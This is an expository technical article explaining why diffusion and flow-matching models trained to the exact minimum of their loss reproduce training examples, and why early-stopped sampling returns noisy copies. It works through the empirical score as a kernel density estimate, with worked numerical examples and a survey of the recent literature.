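# Memorisation in diffusion models: kernel density estimates, early stopping and noisy copies of training data

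## What is a diffusion model trained to do?

A diffusion model is a generative model made up of a neural network and a sampling procedure. It learns from a finite collection of examples, such as photographs or sound recordings, to produce more items of the same kind. Training adds random noise to an example and adjusts the network to estimate that noise more accurately. To generate a new item, the sampling procedure starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. Commercial image generators such as Stable Diffusion work this way.

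The training problem has an optimal solution that can be written in one line of algebra, and running the sampler with it reproduces the training examples. Bertrand and Massias (2026) derive this in the first half of *Diffusion and Flow Matching*, a tutorial given at the machine-learning conference ICML, and then ask, "So why do they generate new samples?" Models in use mostly do generate new samples, although researchers have extracted near-exact training images from some of them. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, take it as plain that practical models produce varied and novel output, so something must keep the trained network away from the optimum of its own training problem. They also point out that this is odd compared with ordinary supervised learning, where a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well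 on new data, because a perfect fit in a diffusion model rules out novelty.

### Adding noise and taking it away

Write $x_0$ for a clean example, a list of $d$ numbers. For a colour image 32 pixels square, $d$ is 3,072. The forward process mixes the example with noise as a variable $t$, the diffusion time, grows from zero:

$$x_t = \sigma(t)\,z + e^{-t}x_0, \qquad \sigma(t) = \sqrt{1 - e^{-2t}},$$

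where $z$ is a list of $d$ independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution. At $t = 0.01$ the example survives at 99% of its strength, under noise with standard deviation 0.14. At $t = 1$ it is down to 37% with noise of 0.93, and by $t = 5$ less than 1% of it remains. The squares of the two coefficients always add up to one, so data with unit variance keep unit variance, and for this reason the literature calls the schedule "variance preserving". Other schedules leave the example at full strength and let the noise grow without limit. The choice matters little for copying: Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, analyse both kinds and find memorisation in both.

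The stochastic differential equation $dx = -x\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB$ describes the same process in continuous time. Here $B$ is Brownian motion, the running total of tiny independent Gaussian increments. The first term shrinks the example towards zero and the second adds noise.

Let $p_t$ be the probability density of $x_t$ when $x_0$ is drawn from the data distribution $p_0$. The score is the gradient of the log density, $\nabla \log p_t(x)$. It is a vector of $d$ numbers that points from $x$ towards more probable values. For a standard Gaussian, the score is $-x$, which points towards the centre and gets longer as $x$ moves away from it.

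The score is all one needs to know about the data in order to run the noising backwards. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, built the modern framework on this fact, drawing on a 1982 theorem of Brian Anderson about time reversal. Start at a large time $T$ and let $u = T - t$ be a clock that runs from noise to data. Then either of these equations takes samples of $p_T$ back to samples of $p_0$:

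$$dx = \left[x + 2\nabla \log p_{T-u}(x)\right]du + \sqrt{2}\,dB \quad \text{(stochastic)}$$

$$dx = \left[x + \nabla \log p_{T-u}(x)\right]du \quad \text{(deterministic)}$$

The deterministic equation is easier to justify. Under the forward process the density changes according to $\partial_t p_t = \nabla\!\cdot(x\,p_t) + \Delta p_t$, where the Laplacian term $\Delta p_t$ describes the spreading that noise causes. Since $\nabla p_t = p_t \nabla \log p_t$, the spreading term equals $\nabla\!\cdot(p_t \nabla \log p_t)$, and the right-hand side becomes $\nabla\!\cdot\left[(x + \nabla \log p_t)\,p_t\right]$. This is how a density changes when every point moves with velocity $-(x + \nabla \log p_t)$ and without randomness, so reversing the sign of the velocity runs the density backwards. The stochastic equation adds fresh noise, which would spread the density, and a second copy of the score term,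 which cancels the spreading. Baptista and colleagues show that there is a family of equations in between, because any amount of fresh noise works if the score term increases to match.

The two equations give the same distribution of $x$ at every time but not the same individual paths. The starting noise determines the output of the deterministic equation, while the stochastic equation can produce different images from the same starting noise.

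In practice nobody can draw from $p_T$, so the sampler starts from a standard Gaussian. The resulting error is usually measured by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model* (Li, Chen and Li, 2024) adapts a bound from earlier work, under which this error is at most of order $\sqrt{d}\,e^{-T}$. For the small colour image and $T = 10$, that is about 0.0025, up to a constant factor. The numerical solver and stopping a little before $t = 0$ also add errors, but Baptista and colleagues count these as controllable. In their account, the only uncontrolled error comes from approximating the score.

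### Why predicting the noise is enough

Nobody knows the score of photographs either. The way round this is an identity known as Tweedie's formula. The density of $x_t$ is an average of Gaussians, one for every clean example that could have led to it:

$$p_t(x) = \int \mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\, e^{-t}x_0,\, \sigma(t)^2 I\right) p_0(x_0)\,dx_0.$$

The notation $\mathcal{N}(x; m, \sigma^2 I)$ stands for the Gaussian density at $x$ with centre $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Differentiating one of these Gaussians multiplies it by $-(x - e^{-t}x_0)/\sigma(t)^2$. Do so under the integral, divide by $p_t(x)$, and the result is

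$$\nabla \log p_t(x) = -\frac{x - e^{-t}\,\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t = x]}{\sigma(t)^2}.$$

The expectation on the right is the average of all clean examples, each weighted by how probable it is given the noisy $x$. It is also the best guess at the clean example in the sense of least squared error. And since $z = (x_t - e^{-t}x_0)/\sigma(t)$, the best guess at the noise follows at once:

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x_t = x] = -\sigma(t)\,\nabla \log p_t(x).$$

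So anyone who has a perfect noise predictor, a perfect denoiser or the score can compute the other two from $x$ and $t$. For example, if the data are one-dimensional and standard Gaussian, the score is $-x$ at every time. Given $x_t = 2$ at $t = 1$, the formulas give a predicted clean value of 0.74 and predicted noise of 1.86. Mixing these in the forward proportions, 0.37 and 0.93, gives back 2.

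Tables of such conversions are common. One appears in the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), which also covers networks that predict a velocity. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) converts the noise prediction of the popular DDPM models into score estimation in a few lines. Flow matching, a newer method that trains a network on velocities, also has a closed-form optimum. Bertrand and Massias derive this optimum, find that it generates only training points, and then use the conversion between velocity and score to conclude that diffusion "suffers from the same curse".

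The equivalence holds for exact functions, but a real network has errors, and the choice of target changes how much those errors matter. Predicted noise is converted to a score by dividing by $\sigma(t)$, which tends to zero with $t$, so the score diverges unless the predicted noise also tends to zero. Baptista and colleagues describe a trade-off in which noise prediction is often easier to optimise, because its exact solution stays bounded, but the diverging score is a poor fit to data with a smooth density and is linked to memorisation.

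### The loss, with and without the data distribution

Training a network $s(x,t)$ to match the score by way of the noise goes by the name of denoising score matching. If the data distribution were available, the quantity to minimise would be the population loss

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_0}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\left\| s\!\left(e^{-t}x_0 + \sigma(t)z,\; t\right) + \frac{z}{\sigma(t)} \right\|^2 .$$

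The network is trained to predict $-z/\sigma(t)$, which depends on the particular noise drawn and is a very noisy estimate of the score. This works because the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the targets, and by Tweedie's formula the average of $-z/\sigma(t)$ over all the combinations of data and noise that could have produced $x$ is the true score. Pascal Vincent proved in 2011 that this loss equals the mean squared distance to the true score plus a constant that does not depend on the network. The book-length *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the proof.

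That constant keeps the loss above zero, because the noise can't be predicted exactly. In the standard Gaussian example, even the best possible predictor of $z$ has a mean squared error of $e^{-2t}$ per coordinate, which is 98% of the noise variance at $t = 0.01$. A high loss at low noise levels is therefore not a sign of a bad network.

Practitioners usually multiply the loss at each time by a weight. The weight $\sigma(t)^2$ cancels the denominators and reduces the loss to the noise-prediction error $\|\hat z - z\|^2$, where $\hat z = -\sigma(t)\,s$. The weight has no effect on the optimum if the network can represent any function, but for a network of limited size it determines how the errors are distributed across noise levels.

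The population loss contains an average over $p_0$, the distribution of all possible photographs, and nobody has that. What one has is $n$ training examples $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and so the loss that a computer can evaluate is the empirical loss

$$L_n(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\left\| s\!\left(e^{-t}y_i + \sigma(t)z,\; t\right) + \frac{z}{\sigma(t)} \right\|^2 .$$

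Bertrand and Massias call the flow-matching counterpart of $L_n$ the "only usable loss". Training can draw new values of $t$ and $z$ without limit, but the clean examples are always the same $n$. This makes copying possible because, as argued above, minimising $L_n$ exactly yields the score of the noised training set (the empirical score) instead of the score of the noised data distribution (the true score). The two losses favour quite different behaviour at small $t$. A predictor that stores all $n$ examples need only find the one nearest to the noisy input and subtract it to recover the noise almost perfectly, with an error far below the minimum achievable on fresh data.

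### Kernel density estimates

The noised training set has a much older name in statistics. Suppose someone has five measurements on a line, at 1.0, 1.3, 2.9, 3.1 and 6.0, and wants a smooth curve for the distribution behind them. A kernel density estimate (KDE) places a small bump on each measurement and averages the bumps. With Gaussian bumps, in any number of dimensions,

$$\hat p_h(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\, y_i,\, h^2 I\right).$$

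The width $h$ is called the bandwidth. At $h = 0.02$, the curve for the five measurements is five separate spikes with almost nothing between them. At $h = 0.5$, the spikes near 1 merge into one hill and those near 3 into another, with a separate hill half as high at 6. At $h = 5$, the curve is a single broad hump that extends far beyond the measurements on both sides. Statisticians choose a bandwidth between these extremes and shrink it as $n$ grows. If they do this carefully, the estimate converges to the true density.

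A sample from a KDE is one of the $n$ training examples, chosen at random, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $h$. The forward process at a small time $t$ gives nearly the same result, with $\sigma(t)$ as the bandwidth, but also shrinks the examples slightly, by a factor of $e^{-t}$. Li and colleagues use this resemblance to show that a sampler with the empirical score, stopped just before the end, returns training examples with a little noise added. They treat the bare training set as a KDE of bandwidth zero. Its total variation distance from any smooth density is 1, however large $n$ is, because a sample from the bare training set is always exactly a training example, while a sample from the density has probability zero of being one. Adding a little noise makes a smaller distance possible.

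### Two meanings of "early stopping"

Stopping just before the end is common practice in sampling, and its usual name, "early stopping", is unfortunately also the name of something else.

Early-stopped sampling ends the denoising process at a small positive time, the cut-off $\delta$, because the formulas divide by the spread $\sigma(t)$, which vanishes as $t$ goes to zero. Song and colleagues, with time running from 0 to 1, used a cut-off of $10^{-3}$ for their variance-preserving sampler and $10^{-5}$ for training. With their noise schedule, a cut-off of $10^{-3}$ leaves noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01. They report that samples made with different cut-offs look the same to the human eye but receive different automatic quality scores. Li and colleagues use $\delta = 0.01$ in a two-dimensional demonstration, with time measured as in the formulas above. The remaining noise there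 has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is easy to see on a plot.

Early-stopped training means ending the optimisation of the network before its loss reaches the minimum, which changes the function the network computes. The stopping point is measured in training time $\tau$, the number of optimisation steps. Early-stopped sampling ends the sampling process early without changing that function. Marion and Wu mean early-stopped training when they name early stopping as a main reason why large models do not memorise, since the number of training steps before memorisation sets in grows in proportion to $n$. Baptista and colleagues use the term in both senses in one paper. The same model may well have undergone both, and a claim about one is not evidence about the other.

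### Novelty and fidelity

Marion and Wu define generalisation as having both novelty, meaning that the samples are not copies of training data, and fidelity, meaning that they have good quality and match the true data distribution. Both are needed, since a model could achieve novelty by generating pure noise or high fidelity by copying training images. Bertrand and Massias add diversity, since a model could produce the same excellent new image repeatedly.

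Novelty is the easier of the two to test. One common rule, which Bertrand and Massias take from Yoon and colleagues, counts a sample as memorised if its distance to the nearest training example is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The factor and the distance measure vary from paper to paper. Fidelity is usually measured by the distance between a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, which barely detects copying. In Marion and Wu's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the generated images as a batch stayed almost equally far from the training images and from held-out images throughout training, even as the model went from making new images to reproducing training images.

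## Which function minimises the training loss exactly?

The empirical loss $L_n$ has a minimiser that anyone can write down and compute without training a network. To derive it, fix a diffusion time $t$ and suppose that the function $s$ may take any value at any point. A noisy point made from the example $y_i$ is $x = e^{-t}y_i + \sigma(t)z$, so the training target $-z/\sigma(t)$ equals $-(x - e^{-t}y_i)/\sigma(t)^2$. Writing the average over noise as an integral over noisy points turns the loss at time $t$ into

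$$\int \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\,e^{-t}y_i,\,\sigma(t)^2 I\right)\left\| s(x,t) + \frac{x - e^{-t}y_i}{\sigma(t)^2}\right\|^2 dx.$$

The value of $s$ at a point $x$ affects the integrand at that $x$ and nowhere else. So one can minimise separately at every point, and at each one the problem is elementary: find the vector with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to $n$ given vectors. Setting the gradient to zero shows that this vector is their weighted mean. The weights are the heights of the $n$ Gaussians at $x$, scaled to add up to one:

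$$w_i(x,t) = \frac{g_i}{g_1 + \dots + g_n}, \qquad g_i = \exp\!\left(-\|x - e^{-t}y_i\|^2 / 2\sigma(t)^2\right).$$

The minimiser, the empirical score, is then

$$\hat s(x,t) = -\frac{x - e^{-t}\hat D(x,t)}{\sigma(t)^2}, \qquad \hat D(x,t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x,t)\,y_i .$$

The function $\hat D$ is the ideal denoiser for the training set. Given a noisy input, it returns a weighted mean of the training examples, with the most weight on those whose scaled-down versions lie closest to the input. Tweedie's formula gives the same result if the training set replaces the data distribution.

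Differentiating the logarithm of the density

$$\hat p_t(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\,e^{-t}y_i,\,\sigma(t)^2 I\right)$$

also produces $\hat s$, term by term. So the exact minimiser of the training loss is the score of a mixture of $n$ equal Gaussians with their centres at the shrunken training examples, which is a kernel density estimate of the shrunken training set with bandwidth $\sigma(t)$.

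Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, interpret $w_i(x,t)$ as the probability that the forward process started from $y_i$, given that it has reached $x$ at time $t$. The denoiser's output is then the mean of the training examples, weighted by these probabilities. If the network also receives each example's label or caption as input, the same argument applies to each label separately, and the mean includes only the examples that share it.

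### Two training points

Suppose the training set consists of the numbers 0 and 4, and the noisy input is 1. Leave out the shrinkage for simplicity. At noise scale 2 the Gaussian around 0 contributes $e^{-1/8} = 0.88$ and the Gaussian around 4 contributes $e^{-9/8} = 0.32$. Scaled to add up to one, these are weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the denoiser returns $0.27 \times 4 = 1.08$. The same calculation at other noise scales gives:

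| Noise scale | Weight on 0 | Weight on 4 | Denoiser output | Score at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.75 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.08 | +0.02 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | about $10^{-7}$ | 0.00 | −4.00 |

At noise scale 2 the two bumps merge into one that peaks at 2, so the score at 1 points weakly to the right, away from the nearer training point. At noise scale 0.5 the score at 1 points left and is two hundred times as large, and the output equals the training point 0 to six decimal places. The change is abrupt because the ratio of the two weights is $e^{-4/\sigma^2}$, so halving the noise scale multiplies the exponent by four.

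Leaving out the shrinkage loses no generality. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* that dividing $x_t$ by $e^{-t}$ restores the clean example to its original scale and leaves noise of scale $\sigma(t)/e^{-t}$. The noise scales of 2 and 0.5 in the example therefore correspond to $t = 0.80$ and $t = 0.11$ in the schedule with shrinkage.

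With images, one weight dominates at far higher noise levels, because squared distances add up over the coordinates. Two $32 \times 32$ colour images that differ by 0.5 in every coordinate have a squared distance of $3{,}072 \times 0.25 = 768$. If we add noise of scale 2 to one of them, four times the difference at any single coordinate, the other image still gets a weight of only about $e^{-96}$, give or take a factor of $e^{14}$. A person would see only static in the noisy image, yet the formula puts nearly all the weight on the image it came from.

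### Where the formula comes from, and flow matching

Tero Karras and colleagues gave this derivation in an appendix to *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022), for the schedule without shrinkage, and referred readers to earlier work by Aapo Hyvärinen and Pascal Vincent for the general theory. The ideal denoiser compares its input with every training example each time it runs, but they noted that this is practical for small datasets and ran it on CIFAR-10.

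*On the Generalization of Diffusion Model* (Yi, Sun and Li, May 2023) gives the same minimiser in noise-prediction form. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, October 2023) gives a version for any Gaussian noise schedule and shows that both earlier formulas are special cases. (Its restatement of the formula by Yi and colleagues omits the original's square root on the shrinkage factor.) Li and colleagues credit the two 2023 papers with the result. The papers' main addition to the 2022 appendix was the question of why a model with this optimum produces anything new.

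The closed-form optimum of flow matching has the same shape. In the usual convention its clock $r$ runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at clean data, the noisy point is $x = (1-r)z + r\,y_i$, and the target for the velocity is $y_i - z$. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, give the minimiser on a finite training set as

$$\hat u(x,r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i(x,r)\,\frac{y_i - x}{1-r},$$

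where the weights $\lambda_i$ are proportional to $\exp\!\left(-\|x - r\,y_i\|^2/2(1-r)^2\right)$. These are the weights of the ideal denoiser again, with $r$ in place of $e^{-t}$ and $1-r$ in place of $\sigma(t)$. The two-point example carries over directly: noise scale 2 corresponds to $r = 1/3$ and noise scale 0.5 to $r = 2/3$, and once the input has the right scaling the weights are the same to the last digit. Flow matching can also start from a distribution other than a Gaussian, such as a uniform one. Its minimiser is still a weighted mean, but the weights come from the density of that starting distribution.

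### Why fresh noise does not help

The derivation above averages over all possible noise, so the more noise samples a training run draws, the closer its computed loss gets to $L_n$, whose minimiser is $\hat s$.

Using fewer noise draws should then make copying less likely, and in one set of experiments it did. *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (2025) studies training with a fixed number $m$ of noise draws per example, and measures memorisation as the share of sampling runs that end at a training example. The first test used Gaussian data and a random-feature network, a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. With 50 draws per example, copying was frequent when there were more features than training examples. It became less frequent as $m$ fell, and it disappeared when the examples outnumbered the features. The second test trained a U-Net, a standard image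 network, on small pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. Copying again increased with $m$ when the network was large for its dataset.

Another argument for the benefit of noise is that it makes the training targets random. The same noisy point can come from several examples, each with its own target, and only the average of those targets equals the optimum. In 2025 John Vastola proposed that this randomness is itself a cause of generalisation. Bertrand and colleagues tested the idea on flow matching by comparing the random target with the exact optimum for 256 pairs of noise and training example. On "two moons", a two-dimensional toy dataset of 50,000 points, the two pointed in different directions until well into the process. On CIFAR-10, which has as many examples but 3,072 dimensions, they were almost parallel before $r$ reached 0.2. This is because, as in the calculation with two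 images above, one weight is close to 1 almost from the start, so the average is almost equal to a single target.

They then removed the randomness by training networks on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, with the exact optimum as the target. These networks generalised as well as the ordinary ones, and in some cases better. This is strong evidence that random targets are not a main cause of generalisation on image data. They may still contribute in low dimensions, where the targets do scatter.

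### Why the minimum is above zero

In the two-point example at noise scale 2, an input of 1 came from 0 in 73% of cases and from 4 in 27%. A function has to return one answer for that input, and the best answer is 1.08, with a mean squared error of $16 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 = 3.1$. More training or capacity cannot lower this error. Marion and Wu attribute it to the noise being continuous, which makes the noisy versions of different examples overlap.

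Xu and colleagues prove that, for a network that predicts the clean example, the lowest possible loss at each noise level is the variance of the clean example given the noisy one, averaged over noisy inputs. For a network that predicts the score, this averaged variance is multiplied by $e^{-2t}/\sigma(t)^4$.

Xu and colleagues also estimated this minimum for three image datasets. It is close to zero up to a critical noise scale, below which noisy images lie so near their sources that an ideal denoiser can tell which image each one came from. Above that scale it climbs steeply, then levels off at the variance of the dataset. CIFAR-10 has the lowest critical scale of the three, which they attribute to its low resolution, because images in fewer dimensions lie closer together and less noise is needed to make them overlap. The other two datasets are both 64 pixels square, and ImageNet has a lower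 critical scale than the face dataset FFHQ because it contains more images.

Xu and colleagues propose subtracting the estimated minimum from the raw loss, to distinguish a poor network from a noise level where even the minimum loss is high. They add that a network that reached the minimum might be overfitting, and recommend using the number only as a yardstick.

### The true score does worse on the training set

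Vincent's identity for the population loss has a counterpart on the training set, with the empirical score in place of the true one. Gu and colleagues show that, up to weighting,

$$L_n(s) = \mathbb{E}\left\| s(x,t) - \hat s(x,t)\right\|^2 + C,$$

where the average runs over times and noisy training examples, and $C$ is again a constant. The cross term between the two parts vanishes because $\hat s$ is the mean of the targets at every point. So every function other than $\hat s$ has a higher training loss, by exactly its mean squared distance from $\hat s$. The true score is such a function, and *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies its excess loss with a known quantity, the Fisher divergence between the noised training set and the noised data distribution.

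Suppose the training points 0 and 4 were drawn from a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. For the same input of 1 at noise scale 0.5, a denoiser that uses the true score returns 1.06, a small correction towards the mean, while the ideal denoiser for the training set returns 0.

| Squared error at input 1, noise scale 0.5 | Training examples | Fresh examples |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser with the true score | 1.12 | 0.24 |
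| Denoiser with the empirical score | about 0 | 1.36 |

During training, a noisy input of 1 came from the training example 0 in all but one case in ten million, so the better denoiser has the higher training loss, even though it has the lower loss on fresh data.

Yi and colleagues prove that at any fixed noise level and any bounded input, the empirical minimiser converges to the true one as $n$ goes to infinity. With a finite training set, though, a function with a lower training loss can be further from the true score.

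### The contrast with supervised learning

In supervised learning, classical theory tied the risk of overfitting to a model's capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Marion and Wu recount that this view broke down around 2017, when several groups reported that neural networks can fit random labels perfectly yet generalise well when trained on real ones. In 2020, Peter Bartlett and colleagues developed the theory of benign overfitting, which describes conditions under which a model fits every training label exactly, including the noise, and still predicts well on new inputs.

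Benign overfitting requires gaps between the training inputs. Fitting $n$ labels exactly determines a function only at the $n$ training inputs, so infinitely many functions fit them. The architecture and the optimiser determine which of these functions training finds, and it is often one that generalises well. Errors from noisy labels can stay confined to tiny neighbourhoods of the training inputs, where new inputs seldom fall.

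For every $t$ above zero, the denoising loss has exactly one minimiser, because Gaussian noise can move an example to any point in space and the loss therefore constrains the function everywhere. Confining overfitting to small neighbourhoods of the training examples does not help either, because each denoising step produces the input of the next, and the empirical score moves the samples into those neighbourhoods.

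In practice, however, the constraint is weaker. At noise scale 0.5, a noisy copy of 0 lands beyond 2 about three times in 100,000 draws, so the network's output halfway between the two training points barely affects the loss. A network can come very close to the minimum loss at low noise and still differ greatly from $\hat s$ in the gaps between examples.

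## Why does stopping the sampler early return noisy copies?

If a sampler uses the empirical score $\hat s$ directly, without a network, we can work out its output exactly. It returns training examples if it runs to $t = 0$, and training examples with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma(\delta)$ if it stops at the cut-off $\delta$. Nearly all practical samplers stop at a cut-off, for numerical reasons unrelated to copying.

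### Why samplers have a cut-off

The empirical score has $\sigma(t)^2$ in its denominator, so at a fixed point away from the training examples it grows like $1/\sigma(t)^2$ as $t$ falls. *Tackling the Singularities at the Endpoints of Time Intervals in Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that at $t = 0$ the score is zero on a training example, and almost everywhere else it is infinitely long and points towards the nearest one. The score grows more slowly along a sampler's path. A noisy copy lies about $\sigma(t)\sqrt{d}$ from its source, so the score's length there is about $\sqrt{d}/\sigma(t)$. For the small colour image with 3,072 numbers, that is about 390 at $t = 0.01$ and 12,000 at $t = 10^{-5}$.

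The score does not always behave like this. For standard Gaussian data, it is $-x$ at all times. *Convergence of denoising diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (2022) identifies two cases in which the true score explodes. In the first, the data lie on a surface of lower dimension than the space around it, as many researchers believe photographs do. In the second, the distribution consists of a finite set of points, as every training set does.

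The training target $-z/\sigma(t)$ grows without limit as $t$ goes to zero. *Soft Truncation* (2021) explains that this makes a loss computed from random draws vary so much that training becomes unstable, so practitioners train only on times between some small positive value and $T$. A sampler that went below that value would run the network at noise levels it was not trained on. Models with a fixed list of noise levels, such as the original DDPM, need no separate cutoff because their smallest noise level is above zero.

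People often choose $\delta$ by trial and error. *Downsizing Diffusion Models for Cardinality Estimation* (2025) uses a small diffusion model to predict how many rows a database query will return. Its procedure starts with $\delta = 1/1280$ and raises it, up to 1/160, if the training loss is too large. The best value was larger for higher-dimensional data.

A smaller cut-off $\delta$ also takes more computing time. In the error analysis of *A Unified Kullback–Leibler Divergence Analysis of Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), the error from the solver's finite steps has a constant that grows like a power of $1/\delta$, so a sampler that stops later needs finer steps. In the same analysis, the target of a sampler with a cut-off is the data distribution smoothed by a little noise. When the training set is used as the data distribution, this smoothed target is a kernel density estimate.

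### Running the noising backwards from the training set

Li and colleagues' argument relies on the fact that time reversal works for any starting distribution $p_0$, not only the distribution of all possible photographs. The reverse equations take $p_T$ back to $p_\delta$ as long as they use the score of $p_t$ at every time in between.

Suppose the forward process starts from the training set, with probability $1/n$ for each example. Its density at time $t$ is then the mixture $\hat p_t$, and the minimiser of the training loss, $\hat s$, is its exact score. Running the reverse equation from $\hat p_T$ with $\hat s$ therefore reproduces $\hat p_t$ exactly at every time, so stopping at the cut-off $\delta$ gives a sample from $\hat p_\delta$. Such a sample has the same distribution as a training example picked at random, multiplied by $e^{-\delta}$, with Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma(\delta)$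 added. At $\delta = 0$ there is no shrinkage or noise, and the sampler returns exact training examples. Gu and colleagues made this point for $\delta = 0$, and Li and colleagues extended it to positive cut-offs.

At $\delta = 0.01$, with pixel values from $-1$ to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.141, which is about 18 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale in each colour channel. The shrinkage moves every pixel value 1% closer to zero, a change of at most 1.3 grey levels. The sampler therefore returns a grainy but easily recognisable copy.

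### What the error bounds cover

A real sampler differs from this ideal because it starts from a standard Gaussian instead of $\hat p_T$. Also, $\hat p_\delta$ differs from a textbook kernel density estimate because its centres are slightly shrunken. Li and colleagues bound each difference in total variation distance, assuming that $\|y_i\| \le d$ for every training example $y_i$.

Proposition 4.2 covers the starting point. Running the same sampler from two different starting distributions can't make them easier to tell apart, so the error at the end is no larger than the error at the start. At time $T$ the only trace of an example is $e^{-T}y_i$, and this gives

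$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac{d}{2}\,e^{-T}.$$

(The proof leaves out a positive term of order $d\,e^{-4T}$ from an intermediate quantity, which makes no practical difference.)

Proposition 4.1 covers the shrinkage. It compares $\hat p_\delta$ with the kernel density estimate that has bandwidth $\sigma(\delta)$ and centres at the original examples. The two mixtures have matching Gaussians of equal width, and the centres of the $i$-th pair are $(1 - e^{-\delta})\|y_i\|$ apart. Averaging over the pairs gives

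$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(1-e^{-\delta})\,\|y_i\|}{2\,\sigma(\delta)} \le \frac{d\sqrt{\delta}}{2}.$$

Theorem 4.3 adds the two bounds. It states that, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, a suitable $T$ and $\delta$ bring the sampler's output within $\varepsilon$ of the kernel density estimate, and that in the limit of infinite $T$ and $\delta = 0$ the output is the training set. Setting $T = \log(d/\varepsilon)$ makes the starting error $\varepsilon/2$, and setting $\delta = \varepsilon^2/d^2$ makes the shrinkage error $\varepsilon/2$ too. The theorem has $\delta = \varepsilon^2/d$ instead, a mistake that remains in the paper's latest listed revision, of 27 January 2024. With that value the bound of Proposition 4.1 becomes $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon/2$, which for the small colour image is 28 times the tolerance. To fix this, one can use $\varepsilon^2/d^2$, or keep the printed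 value and assume that examples are no longer than $\sqrt{d}$, which is true of any image with pixels between $-1$ and 1.

The shrinkage bound is of little use at the cut-offs people choose. Take an image with a typical pixel magnitude of 0.5, whose length is about 28. At $\delta = 0.01$ the bound $d\sqrt{\delta}/2$ is 154, but total variation distance cannot exceed 1. The actual distance between the Gaussian around this image and the one around its dimmed version is 0.67. This is large for a change nobody would see, because dimming shifts thousands of pixel values slightly in a consistent way, and total variation distance depends on their combined effect.

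The argument that the sampler copies training data does not depend on this bound, because dividing the output by $e^{-\delta}$ restores the brightness and gives a kernel density estimate of the original training set with a bandwidth of 0.142. The only remaining error is the starting error, which is about 0.0006 for the same image at $T = 10$.

### The two experiments

Li and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at $(-5, 5)$ with a standard deviation of 3.2 in each direction. They drew 100 training points and ran the stochastic sampler from $T = 5$ in steps of 0.0005, generating 1,000 samples with the empirical score and 1,000 with the true score. With the empirical score and $\delta = 0.01$, the samples formed tight clusters around the 100 training points, as the formula predicts, since the remaining noise is 22 times smaller than the spread of the data.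 With the true score, the samples filled the same region as the training points without clustering on them. The training points lie about 8 from the origin, while the theorem assumes a distance of at most 2 in two dimensions. The proof works for any distance, however, and for these points the starting error is about 0.03.

The image experiment used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and compared three rows of pictures. The top row showed original images. The middle row showed draws from a kernel density estimate with a tenth of the bandwidth recommended by Scott's rule, a standard formula. In 3,072 dimensions, the recommended bandwidth almost equals the standard deviation of the data, so a tenth of it adds noise with a standard deviation about 10% of the data's. The bottom row came from a diffusion sampler that used the empirical score, took at most 18 steps and stopped early. The bottom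 two rows look alike, and both show recognisable CIFAR-10 images with noise on them. Stopping the sampler at a different step did not change this.

The CIFAR-10 comparison was made by eye, without measuring distances, but it only has to illustrate a theorem. Neither experiment trained a network, so they show how the optimum of the training loss behaves, not whether trained networks get close to it. The paper's other main result is that the empirical score approaches the true score as $n$ grows, so a generator like this one can copy training data while its score counts as accurate.

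### Scores that are only close to the empirical score

The conclusion matters mainly if it also holds for approximations of $\hat s$. *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models* (2025) credits Pidstrigach (2022) with showing that, under perfect sampling, any score function close enough to the empirical score also recovers the training data.

For the stochastic sampler, a standard result on changing the drift of a random process (Girsanov's theorem) gives a version with numbers. If two samplers start from $\hat p_T$, one with the score $s$ and the other with $\hat s$, their outputs at the cut-off differ by at most

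$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 \int_\delta^T \mathbb{E}\left\|s(x,t) - \hat s(x,t)\right\|^2 dt},$$

where the expectation runs over noisy training examples. The integrand is the excess training loss at time $t$, the amount by which the loss of $s$ exceeds the minimum. A total excess of 0.02 would put the output within 0.1 of the distribution of noisy copies.

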